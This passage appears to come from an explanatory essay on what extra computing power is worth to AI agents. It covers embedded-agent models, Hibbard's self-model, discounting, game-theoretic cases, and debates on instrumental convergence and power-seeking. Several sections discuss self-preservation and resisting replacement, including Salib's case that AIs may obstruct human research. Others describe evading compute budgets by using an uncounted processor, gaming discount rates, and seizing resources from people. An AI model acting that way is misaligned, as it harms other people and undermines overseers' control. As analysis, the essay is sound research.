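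The modeller can also put the thinking itself into the environment. The state would include the number of operations performed so far, and "think for another second" would become an action that raises the quality of the answer according to the agent's performance profile. This gives the correct values, 47.8 and 67.0. But somebody has to know the profile beforehand, and the model still assumes that deciding when to stop takes no time. Dean and Boddy made the same assumption about their robot's schedule. Such a model doesn't help an agent that has to find out how it would think on hardware it has never used.

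### Letting the environment run the agent

Orseau and Ring tried to remove the boundary between agent and environment entirely, working in stages. They start from Russell's bounded optimality, in which a program runs on a given machine for a fixed time at each step, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program has no answer by then, the machine takes a default action. The agent therefore has a reason to finish quickly, but no reason to look for a faster machine, because its machine is fixed from outside.

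Orseau and Ring next move the agent's program and memory into the environment. At each step, the agent proposes the next version of itself, and the environment produces the actual next version, which may be different. Such an agent can predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. They argue that neither AIXI nor its bounded version can predict such changes even in principle. The same goes for the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the new version is better.

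An environment that contains the agent's code can treat particular agents differently. For any reward-seeking agent, there is an environment that gives that agent no reward and gives every other agent the full reward. So no agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run. An agent also cannot always be certain whether its environment has altered its memory, according to a result Hibbard describes. He suggests that an agent with a small secure memory could keep codes there to check the rest of its memory, which would give it a reason to protect the secure part above all.

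At this stage a separate, unlimited computer still runs the program and returns the result immediately. In the last stage, the environment does the computing too. Orseau and Ring no longer need a time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. Actions and observations also disappear as separate things, and only a sequence of agent states π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on remains. The value of a sequence up to time t − 1 is

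V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

The sum runs over every state the agent might be in next. Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces that state, u is the utility of the sequence so far, and γₜ is the weight on utility at time t. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those no longer than their designers are prepared to write.

One of their illustrations uses the Game of Life, again with a patch of cells as the agent. Its utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, called its heart, stays intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so the best initial patch is the one whose heart survives longest. The patch may have to detect gliders and avoid them in sophisticated ways, but if detection takes too many time steps, a glider will arrive before the patch can avoid it.

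This framework can represent all the hidden incentives. A program that acquires better hardware, or protects what it has, scores higher if that raises utility. However, the maximisation covers only the initial program. After that, the environment runs, and Orseau and Ring write that only processes that set the initial program, such as programmers, make a genuine choice. The equation ranks designs but does not give the running agent a method for deciding whether to buy a processor.

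Hibbard's criticism of the framework is that nobody knows ρ, and the framework includes no way to learn ρ because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. Nobody can therefore use it to calculate what a gigabyte of memory is worth.

Agents that treat their own future versions as ordinary parts of the world face a further difficulty. In work announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares show that, in one model based on formal logic, simple approaches can let an agent put off an important task forever through incorrect reasoning, because each version can conclude that a later one will do it.

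### Learning what more compute is worth

Hibbard's own proposal is somewhat less general but provides a method of calculation. He starts with an agent that works out the value of an action by looking ahead. It estimates the probability of each observation that might follow, adds the utility to the discounted value of its best next action, and repeats this for every later step. In any realistic environment this calculation is far too long, so the agent has to approximate. With more computing power, it would approximate better and collect more utility.

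The agent cannot predict this benefit, because its forecast uses its current model of the world and set of possible actions. The forecast does not account for the model becoming more accurate after an upgrade. To calculate the benefit directly, the agent would have to use the smaller computer to work out what it would decide with the larger one. In principle it could do this by simulating the larger computer slowly, but as Hibbard puts it, "the environment won't wait".

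Suppose an agent at speed 1 wants to know what it would decide at speed 8. In the running example, an agent at speed 8 thinks for 4.6 seconds and performs 36.9 billion operations. The agent at speed 1 would need at least 36.9 seconds to simulate this, and it would lose 73.8 units because of the delay. By then it would already have the better decision, so the simulation would not help it decide whether to buy the processor for that decision.

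#### The definition step by step

Hibbard's remedy is for the agent to learn a model of itself from experience, in the same way that it learns a model of its environment. The agent looks back at what followed its past actions and learns to predict the value of new ones. In outline, it does the following:

1. It records every action it has taken and every observation it has made.
2. For each past action, it adds up the utility that followed, up to the present, with later steps counting for less.
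3. It gives a value of zero to any action that raised its score by changing what people want.
4. It finds the program that best explains these values as a result of the actions, treating shorter programs as more probable to begin with.
5. It uses this program to predict the probability of each possible value for each action it could take next, and averages them.
6. It takes the action with the highest average.

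The second step needs a correction, because a recent action has had less time to collect utility than an old one. If uⱼ is the utility at step j, the present step is t and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the value of an action at step i is

(Σ γ^(j−i) uⱼ) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)), with j running from i to t.

For example, suppose that utility is 0.5 at every step and γ is 0.9. The discounted sum over three steps is 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355. Dividing it by 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 gives 5, which is also the sum if the same utility continued forever. The agent can therefore compare an upgrade it made three steps ago with one it made three hundred steps ago.

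Hibbard's agent needs the third step because it takes its utility from human values, which it learns and keeps updating. Without this step, it could score well by making people easier to please. The agent compares how people before the action and people after it would rate the same events, and rejects the action if the later ratings are higher on a chosen measure.

The fifth step looks only one action ahead, so the agent doesn't need to assume anything about what it will be like in the future. If adding processors has usually led to higher utility, for whatever reason, the best explanatory program will probably reflect that, and the agent will value adding another. The agent avoids circularity by learning only an approximate model of itself, so it never has to contain a full copy. Hibbard compares this approach to predicting the performance of chess programs. Their playing strength varies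 fairly regularly with how many moves ahead they search, so a programmer can predict how well an improved program will play before building it.

Hibbard also describes a version in which the agent learns from its observations as well as its actions. He likens the simpler version to learning an Atari game from the score without seeing the screen. The fuller version should learn faster, but the agent doesn't know what it will observe after its next action, so it has to predict the possible observations with its model of the environment and average over them.

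#### Being predicted

The definition includes an unusual action, letting chance choose, which Hibbard needs because other agents may have more compute. In matching pennies, two players each place a coin heads or tails up. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. A player with enough compute to model a deterministic opponent can predict its choices and win every time.

Hibbard simulated players that used lookup tables to learn each other's habits, with the winner's table growing and the loser's shrinking. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually got all the table space and the other never recovered. A player that chooses at random wins half its games on average against any opponent. Hibbard's agent learns from its own record when choosing at random works better, and by doing so it can avoid losing every game without matching its opponent's compute.

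#### What the self-model cannot estimate

The agent learns the value of an upgrade from the results of earlier upgrades, so it has no evidence about one it has never tried. Hibbard therefore proposes three stages. In the first, the agent only observes and builds a model of the world while safer agents act. In the second, its designers force upgrades on it, along with damage, protective measures and random choices, so that it learns the effects of each. The agent chooses freely only in the third stage.

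Even then, the agent has to extrapolate beyond the cases it has tried, which works only if the value of compute changes smoothly. Suppose the agent of the running example has tried speeds 1, 2 and 4 and earned 47.8, 67.0 and 80.0 units a decision. The second doubling gained about two thirds as much as the first. If the agent assumes that the gain from the next doubling will shrink in the same proportion, it predicts 88.8 units at speed 8, close to the true figure of 88.3. Extrapolation fails for the delivery robot. If it has tried speeds of 1, 1.2 and 1.4 billion operations a second, it has scored 75 every time and will conclude that more speed is worthless, although it would score 88 at 1.5 billion.

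Like Hutter's robot with the flat battery, the agent cannot learn from its own destruction. It can learn about partial damage and guess that total damage would be worse. It may also credit an upgrade with results that had other causes, because the values include everything that happened afterwards. If its designers added processors just before an easy run of tasks, it would overestimate the value of processors. Trying upgrades at random times would reduce this error but lead to some bad decisions.

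Finding the best explanatory program requires far more computing than any real system could provide, so the agent has to approximate that as well. Modelling itself also leaves the agent less time for its other problems. Hibbard doesn't claim to have proved that the agent will behave as its designers intend. His best answer is that its predictions are "probably approximately accurate".

He concludes that the program must be able to use more hardware, but that its designers should not build in a rule to acquire it, because an agent that follows such a rule may take resources from people. The agent should acquire hardware only when it predicts that doing so will increase utility. It should also be able to check that new hardware computes correctly. If faulty processors have led to low values in the past, it can learn to avoid hardware that fails the same checks.

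### Discounting by the processor's clock

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes the common practice of multiplying future utility by γ for each time step. In a Cartesian model, a time step is one exchange of action and observation, and the agent cannot change how long it lasts. An embedded agent might count steps by the ticks of its own processor, in which case changing its speed would change how much it discounts utility over a given period.

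Suppose a designer writes a program that multiplies future rewards by 0.99 for each processor step. At one step a second, a reward 100 seconds away is worth 0.99^100, or 0.37 of its full value. At two steps a second, the same reward is 200 steps away and worth only 0.13, about a third as much, even though it arrives at the same moment. The agent therefore has a reason to slow its own clock. At one step every two seconds, the reward would be worth 0.61, and if the agent could switch itself off until just before the reward arrived, the reward would be worth almost its full value.

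The agent has to weigh this reason against the benefits of speed. In the running example, doubling the speed from 1 to 2 raises the net value of a decision from 47.8 to 67.0, a factor of 1.4. If the agent receives that value at a fixed time d seconds from now, doubling the speed also multiplies it by 0.99^d. The two effects cancel when d is about 34 seconds. The agent should prefer the faster processor for rewards that arrive sooner than that and the slower one for rewards that arrive later.

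The designer can remove the agent's reason to slow its processor by discounting reward for each second that passes in the world instead of each processor step. At a factor of 0.99 a second, a reward 100 seconds away is worth 0.37 of its full value at any processor speed. The agent then needs a clock that runs independently of its processor, and the designer has to stop the agent from gaining by setting that clock back.

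## When more computing is worth little or does harm

A free processor seems unable to harm the agent that receives it. Omohundro's curve of utility against resources never falls, because an agent can leave spare compute idle. Good's theorem, from *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), similarly shows that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that chooses well.

Good compares choosing an action now with learning some fact x first and then taking the action that looks best given x. Learning first cannot be worse on average, because the agent could still respond to every x with the action it would have taken anyway:

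average over x of [highest expected utility of any action, given x] ≥ highest expected utility of any action without x.

Suppose again that traffic leaves the delivery robot a 70 percent chance of reaching the bridge before it closes. Trying for the bridge is worth 83.1 and the detour is worth 75, so the robot tries. If a free traffic report reveals whether the robot would arrive in time, it can take the detour when it would be late. Its expected value is then 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 75 = 85.5, so the report is worth 2.4. A free report that could never change the robot's route would be worth nothing, but it would do no harm.

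Strictly, Good's theorem is about new facts, while a computation only works out what the agent's facts already imply. The theorem extends to computation if the agent treats the result of a calculation as uncertain, as Russell and Wefald's programs do.

The argument from idle processors and Good's theorem both need further assumptions:

- The agent pays nothing to get, store or use the extra compute or information.
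- It can judge when more thinking will help.
- Nobody else behaves differently because the agent has more compute or knows more.
- Its goals stay the same.
- It doesn't want to be ignorant of anything for its own sake.

Bostrom notes that the last assumption and the one about other people often fail in the real world. The assumption about judgement can fail too. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Dana Nau described board games in which a program that looks further ahead chooses worse moves. The program's estimates of distant positions contain errors, and in those games the usual way of combining the estimates makes the errors larger with each extra move the program looks ahead. A program that accounted for this would search less deeply, so the extra computing does harm only because the program overestimates its value.

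### When the agent has little use for more

An agent with access to good advice may not need to think much for itself. Suppose that after 3 seconds an expert gives the agent of the running example a free answer worth 90 units. The agent nets 84 after the loss from delay. Raising its speed from 1 to 4 would be worth 32.2 units a decision without the expert, but is worth nothing with the expert, because the agent's own thinking would still net only 80. The agent would need a speed of about 5.4 to do as well by itself.

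Some improvements in reasoning are worth little in the agent's situation. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent. A bookmaker could offer it a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. An agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by staying inconsistent. Removing the inconsistencies can also take a lot of computing. Checking 50 statements for consistency by trying every combination of true and false involves 2^50 cases, which would take about 13 days at a billion cases a second.

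Compute also takes resources to keep. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then needs to process less information, and it digests part of its own brain. Bostrom uses the animal to illustrate an agent that prefers less intelligence when intelligence takes a lot of resources to maintain. The agent in the running example can face the same choice. If it runs at speed 2 and has three decisions left, halving its speed would lose it 57.6 units, so it should sell half its processors for any price above that. For the same reason, it should not buy an upgrade it will use for only a few decisions.

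Goals that an agent can fully achieve also limit what compute is worth, but they don't always stop the agent from acquiring more. Suppose again that an agent wants 32 paperclips, and that it has made them, with a 1 percent chance of a miscount. Success is worth 100 units, and each check finds 90 percent of any remaining errors. The first check is worth 0.9 units, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If each check uses resources worth 0.05 units, the agent checks twice and stops. If checking uses nothing the agent wants for other purposes, Bostrom argues that it would keep checking and keep acquiring resources for more checks. A modest goal therefore restrains an agent only if computing uses up something the agent values, or if its goals count against acquiring more.

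### When others can see the computer

An agent cannot always avoid the harm from an extra processor by leaving it idle, because other people may respond to the fact that the agent has it. Game theorists and decision theorists have studied several such situations.

#### The agent that can simulate its predictor

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills two boxes and then offers them to an agent. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

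The computer scientist Gary Drescher raised a version in which the agent has more compute than the predictor. The predictor cannot fully simulate the agent. It knows only how the agent reasons and how powerful the agent's computer is. The agent, however, can simulate the predictor.

Suppose the agent treats its choice as settling what a good predictor would have expected, unless it has already worked out the prediction. With a slow computer, it cannot work out the prediction, so it reasons that taking one box goes with $1 million and taking both goes with $1,000, and it takes one. With a fast computer, it simulates the predictor and learns what the closed box contains. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more either way, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this from its general knowledge of the agent, so it leaves the closed box empty.

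| Agent | Choice | Closed box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow computer | Closed box only | $1 million | $1 million |
| Fast computer, simulates the predictor | Both boxes | Empty | $1,000 |
| Fast computer, known to have committed in advance to one box | Closed box only | $1 million | $1 million |

The fast computer leaves the agent $999,000 worse off unless the agent commits before using it and the predictor knows about the commitment. An agent that could not commit should be willing to pay up to $999,000 to get rid of the extra processors in front of the predictor.

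This loss depends on a disputed view of rational choice. Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should take both boxes however fast it computes, because its choice cannot change what is already in them. If they are right, the slow agent should also take both boxes and would get $1,000 too, so the fast computer makes no difference.

#### Players who cannot count to ten

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 units if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If they play ten rounds and both know it, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Both defect throughout and get 10 units each, although they could have had 30 each by cooperating.

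Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) that this reasoning can fail for players with limited memory. He modelled each player as an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move and, together with the other player's move, its next state.

An automaton needs only two states to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. The only way to earn more against it than the 30 units from constant cooperation is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 31. That requires counting to ten, which takes ten states. A player with nine states can defect in the ninth round at the latest, which earns only 29. If neither player has more than nine states, both do best to keep cooperating.

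A player that secretly adds a tenth state to its automaton gains one unit, but it loses 20 if the other player sees the addition and starts defecting at once. Neyman also proved that in long games, players who choose their automata partly at random can cooperate almost fully even with far more states than there are rounds, so a little extra memory need not end cooperation.

In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2015), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass replace the fixed limit with a deduction from the player's payoff. Each player chooses a program, and the payoff can depend on how much computation the program uses. Suppose the memory needed to count rounds lowers a player's payoff by 1.5 units. Counting would gain the player only 1 unit in the ten-round game, so neither player counts and both earn 30. If the deduction falls to half a unit, each player gains by counting and defecting in the last round.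 Cooperation is then no longer stable, and if the players fall back on constant defection, each earns 20 units less than before.

Halpern and Pass also consider a case in which using memory lowers only one player's payoff. That player cooperates to the end, while the other counts the rounds and defects in the last one. With the payoffs above, the first player earns 27 and the second earns 31. This outcome is stable if counting would lower the first player's payoff by more than 2 units, since otherwise that player would gain by defecting in the ninth round. The player who can use memory without a penalty does better than its opponent and better than it would under full cooperation.

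More compute can hurt an agent in these games because the players' interests partly coincide. In a game of pure conflict such as matching pennies, extra options never lower the payoff a player can guarantee. An agent in such a game can therefore safely accept free compute, even if its opponent sees it do so.

#### Committing before thinking

Daniel Kokotajlo described another danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). An agent that binds itself to a demand early can force others to give way, if they find out in time. Agents may therefore hurry to commit before they have thought carefully, and an agent that thinks longer may find that someone else has already committed.

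Suppose two agents have to divide 100 units. If both think first, they settle on 50 each. If one commits at once to taking 80 and the other thinks, the thinker works out what has happened and accepts the remaining 20, since refusing would leave it with nothing. If both commit at once, their demands conflict and both get nothing.

An agent that expects the other to commit with probability q gets 80(1 − q) units on average by committing and 20q + 50(1 − q) by thinking first, so committing is better whenever q is below 0.6. If the agents are alike and neither can tell what the other will do, each commits with probability 0.6 in equilibrium. Each then expects 32 units, although each would get 50 if both thought first.

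More computing can weaken an agent's bargaining position, because another agent gains by committing to a demand only if the first agent can work out that commitment. The first agent can protect itself by deciding beforehand how to respond to unfair demands. For example, if it accepts a demand for 80 of 100 units only 60 percent of the time, the other agent can expect 48 units from making that demand, less than the 50 it would get from an even split. But the first agent has to choose this policy before it learns of any commitment, and the other agent has to know about the policy.

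Bostrom writes that an agent may have reasons to remain less informed, including strategic commitments, signalling and other people's preferences. A client may not want to negotiate with an agent that can calculate the lowest offer the client would accept. Bostrom also cautions that when an agent may face other powerful agents, the reasons to acquire resources are complicated in ways nobody fully understands.

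### When improvement changes the goals

An upgrade that changes the agent's goals can be worse than no upgrade. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) uses this possibility to challenge the usual expectation that a capable AI would improve itself as soon as it could. The paper takes the standard argument that advanced AI threatens humans and applies it to the AI's own successors. If intelligence can serve any goal, if most goals give an agent reasons to gather resources, and if it is hard to give a system the right goals, then a less capable AI also has reason to fear a more capable one.

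He considers a paperclip-making AI that builds a stronger version of itself. If each system earns reward only for the clips it makes, giving the successor a copy of the reward rule creates a competitor. Even if both systems serve exactly the same reward rule, their values may differ, because a trained system may learn to value something that merely accompanied reward in training. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal, while its successor learns to value casting metal because casting makes more clips. From the first AI's point of view, the successor wastes metal.

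Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for opening chests with keys. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, the program still collected all the keys. It had learned to value the keys at least as much as the chests.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and giving an improved system the same goals. Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger first and learn to pass on their goals last, because each ability seems to require most of what the one before it requires. He therefore predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would prefer to pause until they could pass on their goals. He also argues that they could hold one another to a pause more easily than humans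 can, for instance by showing each other their code.

#### Does new hardware escape the argument?

The agent in the running example runs the same program on a faster processor instead of training a successor. Salib calls this "a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement" but raises two difficulties. Building better hardware could take many actions in the physical world, perhaps including building a semiconductor factory, which would make people more likely to notice. Speed might also produce new goals. A simulated human brain running very fast would solve problems differently from the person it copied, give up different opportunities by spending time on a task, and find it hard to deal with a slow world.

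The first difficulty hardly affects an agent that can rent existing processors. The force of the other depends on what the agent does with the hardware:

- If it performs the same calculation in less time, it reaches the same answer sooner, and its goals have no obvious way to change.
- If it thinks further before each choice, it may find plans that it would otherwise have missed. A program with an explicit utility function still judges those plans by the same standard. A trained system whose goals exist only in its learned habits offers no such guarantee.
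- If it uses the hardware to keep learning, or to run many copies of itself, Salib's argument applies almost in full. Copies that each want to bend metal themselves would compete, and large groups can behave in ways that no member wants.

An agent unsure whether to buy more computing power can first test itself by thinking for longer than usual and checking whether its choices still serve its goals. An agent at speed 1 needs 36.9 seconds to do the computation of an agent at speed 8, which leaves a net value of 23.7 instead of 47.8. Each test therefore loses 24.1 units of value, which the agent can easily recover if it has many decisions ahead.

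In the running example, a slow agent can justify taking more risk for an upgrade than a fast one can. Suppose that decisions made with altered goals are worthless by the agent's present standards. Doubling its speed from 1 to 2 raises the net value of a decision from 47.8 to 67.0, so the upgrade is worthwhile if the chance of altered goals is below 29 percent. The limit falls to 9 percent for an upgrade from speed 4 to 8, and to 3 percent from 16 to 32. These limits halve if an agent with altered goals would undo as much as it would have achieved with its goals intact.

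Refusing to improve also has dangers. One, which Salib mentions, is that developers who build a better model are likely to stop running the old one. Suppose an agent at speed 1 has an even chance of being replaced by a system with unrelated goals, and doubling its speed would remove this threat. Keeping its present hardware is then worth only 23.9 units a decision, and the upgrade is worthwhile unless the chance that it alters the agent's goals exceeds 64 percent. Salib sees the threat of replacement as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it can equally be a reason for them to improve.

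### Is compute useful for almost any goal?

These exceptions don't settle whether compute is usually worth having. Bostrom and Omohundro claim that it is, for most agents with most goals. Philosophers have recently tried to state that claim precisely, and several doubt that it holds in the form that makes people worry about AI.

#### A formal defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers one of the most general defences. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, but an observer knows almost nothing about which outcomes it prefers. Tarsney represents this ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome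 over any other, rules out no range of utility functions, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

He then compares positions by the lotteries they make available. If one position offers every lottery that another does, and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it, though not certain to. If the agent can also take any of the other position's lotteries and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, it will choose the larger position with probability 1, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

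Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute may extend an agent's lotteries in every direction, because they raise its chance of success at whatever it attempts. But he calls this application "a bit more tenuous", since it assumes that a generic resource helps with every end. The assumption fails for the delivery robot, which gains nothing from a small increase in speed.

Another exception is an agent that can already guarantee some outcome. Extra compute cannot make that outcome more than certain, so it cannot extend the agent's set of achievable lotteries in every direction. If the guaranteed outcome is the agent's favourite, the extra compute is worth nothing to it.

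Tarsney treats improved thinking separately, as a way to extract more information from evidence the agent already has. If the improvement is free, the agent can ignore whatever it works out, so it keeps every lottery it had before. This is Good's argument and needs the same assumptions. But if a predictor empties a box because the agent has become smarter, the agent loses lotteries it used to have.

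Even with these assumptions, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what random agents prefer. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/2. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and two worthless prefers the second, where its expected utility is 3/5 rather than 1/2. Which position is better therefore depends on how many outcomes the agent finds good. The same is true of choosing between a computer that is good at avoiding disasters and one that is good at finding rare successes.

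#### Biases without a drive for compute

J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He also supposes that an agent's basic desires are random and asks which choices instrumental rationality then favours. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or give it more choices later, but none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-improvement and acquiring resources. On this analysis, an agent with random desires favours getting a processor only when the processor happens to bring one of those three benefits, for instance by making new actions possible.

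Gallow also objects that a defender can make the claim true by definition, since power is trivially useful if it means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. Tarsney concedes that his simplest results are elementary but denies that they are empty, because they imply that agents will sometimes give something up or take risks for a better position.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why an agent might count people's ability to override it as a disadvantage, offers a different answer to Gallow. It derives the direction of this effect from premises about the agent's need to persist, without assuming a distribution of goals, so doubts about the choice of distribution don't affect the argument. But it leaves the size of the effect open. For compute, the size matters most, because an agent that is already fast gains so little from more speed that it may sensibly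 spend its money on something else.

#### More than what?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. If it means making the goal more likely, the action must be compared with something, and Sharadin shows that the obvious baselines fail. Inaction, for example, cannot be the baseline, because doing nothing is sometimes the best way to get what one wants. He concludes that an action promotes a goal only relative to another action.

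Bostrom's argument then has two versions. The first compares acquiring extreme resources with acquiring none. Extreme resources do promote almost any goal better, but agents will rarely face only those two options. The second compares extreme resources with moderate ones. Acquiring extreme resources instead of moderate ones would be dangerous, but many goals gain nothing from it. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million.

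The same test applies to speed. Raising the delivery robot's speed from 1 billion to 1.5 billion operations a second helps it deliver early, but raising it only to 1.4 billion does not. One reply is that few goals are as simple as buying gum. When success comes in degrees, more speed often keeps helping, as in the running example. Even the gum buyer faces some chance that the shop has closed, which a large enough fortune could reduce.

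Sharadin can accept that such tiny benefits exist. He thinks it likely that reasons to seek extreme resources would be very weak, and that agents would often have strong reasons to be content with moderate amounts. His disagreement with Bostrom is therefore partly about how much an agent must give up to get more resources. Bostrom expects an advanced agent to give up so little that even slight benefits justify collecting more.

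#### Useful and pursued

Even if compute helps with most goals, agents may not do whatever it takes to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom too quickly infers that an agent will pursue whatever would help it achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

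In the running example, an agent at speed 1 with 50 decisions ahead would gain 960 units by taking over a neighbour's processor. If the neighbour's loss counts as 1,000 units under its goals, it leaves the processor alone, although the processor would be just as useful. Omohundro's claim allows for this, since he says only that drives will be present unless something counteracts them. Thorstad and Omohundro differ mainly over how likely an AI's other values are to be strong enough to counteract these drives.

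Thorstad also argues against theorems, such as those of Turner and colleagues, that infer what agents will do from how many possible goals favour each option. Suppose designers replace an agent's single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. By the same counting argument, most goals would now favour Dreamland. If defenders of the theorems accept this, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If defenders reply that an intelligent agent would see all those states as much the same, they can no longer rely on counting states.

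An agent would accept more compute if it had to give up nothing to get it, and we can see this without counting how many possible goals favor it. But whether it would give something up or take risks for more compute depends on its actual goals, and Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of future AIs will be anything like random.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources and continued operation may become useful to a system that doesn't want them for their own sake, but whether this happens depends on the system and the constraints on it. They conclude that a capable AI need not seek power.

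The argument that agents in general would want more computing power is strongest when an agent could come to dominate everyone else. Tarsney shows that nearly all agents would prefer to be able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, so a good chance of gaining that ability would tempt most of them unless their present prospects were already excellent or the attempt required great sacrifices. Bostrom likewise argues that an agent with nearly unlimited goals that could become the first superintelligence would put a very high value on improving its own thinking. But when many agents have similar power, Tarsney points out, seeking more power usually carries great risks and closes off attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life.

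## Budgets, charges and what experiments show

An agent's designer has some control over how much the agent gains from more computing. A fixed budget caps the operations, time or energy the agent may use. A charge sets no limit but subtracts some utility for each operation. A designer might use either one to save on electricity, to leave the machine free for other people, or to stop a system from doing much without supervision. Both rules make the agent think less, and both change how much a processor the rule doesn't cover is worth to it.

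### A charge and a budget in the running example

Suppose the designer charges the agent of the running example 3 units for every billion operations. At speed 1, each second of thought now subtracts 5 units instead of 2. The agent should stop when 10 exp(−t/10) = 5, which gives t = 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.9 seconds. The decision is then worth 50 units. The delay subtracts 13.9 and the charge 20.8, so the agent nets 15.3, compared with 47.8 without the charge.

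Whether charging the agent for computing is an improvement depends on what the computing uses up. If a billion operations takes electricity and hardware worth 3 units to the designer, an agent that isn't charged would think for 16.1 seconds, use 48.3 units' worth of computing, and leave the designer half a unit worse off than if it had acted at once. If the hardware would otherwise stand idle, the charge only makes the agent's decisions worse. With the charge, the agent thinks for 6.9 seconds and nets 36.1 units before the charge is subtracted, 11.7 less than it would net by thinking for 16.1 seconds.

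A budget of 7 billion operations has almost the same effect as the charge. When the budget runs out, a little more thought would add about 5 units a second to the value of the decision and delay would take away 2, so extra operations would be worth about 3 units per billion to the agent. But if the decision is worth twice as much, the agent facing the charge thinks for 13.9 seconds, while the agent with a budget still stops after 7.

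Suppose the agent could also use a second processor of speed 1 that the designer doesn't count, perhaps one in a neighbour's office, and that the two processors can share work perfectly.

| Rule on the agent's own processor | Net without the uncounted processor | Net with it | What it is worth per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 47.8 | 67.0 | 19.2 |
| Budget of 7 billion operations | 36.3 | 61.8 | 25.5 |
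| Charge of 3 units per billion operations | 15.3 | 47.8 | 32.5 |

The uncounted processor is worth most to the charged agent, which can move all its thinking there and avoid the charge. It wouldn't use its own processor as well, because each second of work on it would save 2 units by bringing the decision forward a second, but add 3 units of charge.

If the designer does count the second processor, it is worth only 8.0 units to the charged agent, while a program that needs half as many operations is worth 25.0. Without a charge, each was worth 19.2. Charging for all the hardware therefore makes better software more attractive and extra hardware less attractive, which is probably what the designer wanted. If the charge leaves out some hardware, that hardware becomes more attractive to the agent than any processor was without a charge.

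The designer could try to close the gap with a penalty. If there is a 10 percent chance of discovering that the agent used the neighbour's processor, the penalty has to exceed 325 units per decision before the agent would rather leave the processor alone.

### Limits that the agent shares

Omohundro discusses a strict version of the budget, in which a system's values allow it to run only on a particular piece of hardware, for a set period, with a fixed amount of energy and other resources. He thinks such a system would probably be safe, but it would be less powerful than a freer one and couldn't respond creatively to the unexpected.

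Omohundro also wants mathematical proofs that a system will run only on specified hardware. Such a proof can only bound the probability of failure, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit in memory. The proof also covers only a model of the hardware, and the real hardware may differ. An agent whose goals conflict with the limit has a reason to look for those differences, so he thinks it is much better to build agents that want to obey their limits. As a fallback, he suggests building in simple actions that are provably safe, such as switching off when anything is not as expected.

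An agent that wants to obey a narrow rule can still defeat the rule's purpose. Omohundro imagines giving the chess robot a strong aversion to standing within ten feet of a cash machine. It still wants money, so it robs people from just outside that distance. The charge in the running example has the same weakness if it covers only the agent's own processor.

Ordinary software doesn't raise this problem, because it has no goals for a limit to conflict with. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) points out that an operating system imposes resource limits on a program from outside, and that the program never weighs whether to stop. He argues that systems that work out their own course of action need budgets they can reason about, and counts runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of today's AI agents.

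The delivery robot shows why it matters whether the agent knows its budget. Suppose the faster robot has a cap of 150 billion operations, too few for its bridge plan. If it doesn't know about the cap, it computes for 75 seconds, gets no usable result, and takes the detour for a score of 73.75. If it knows, it takes the detour at once and scores 75.

### Programs that pay for each decision

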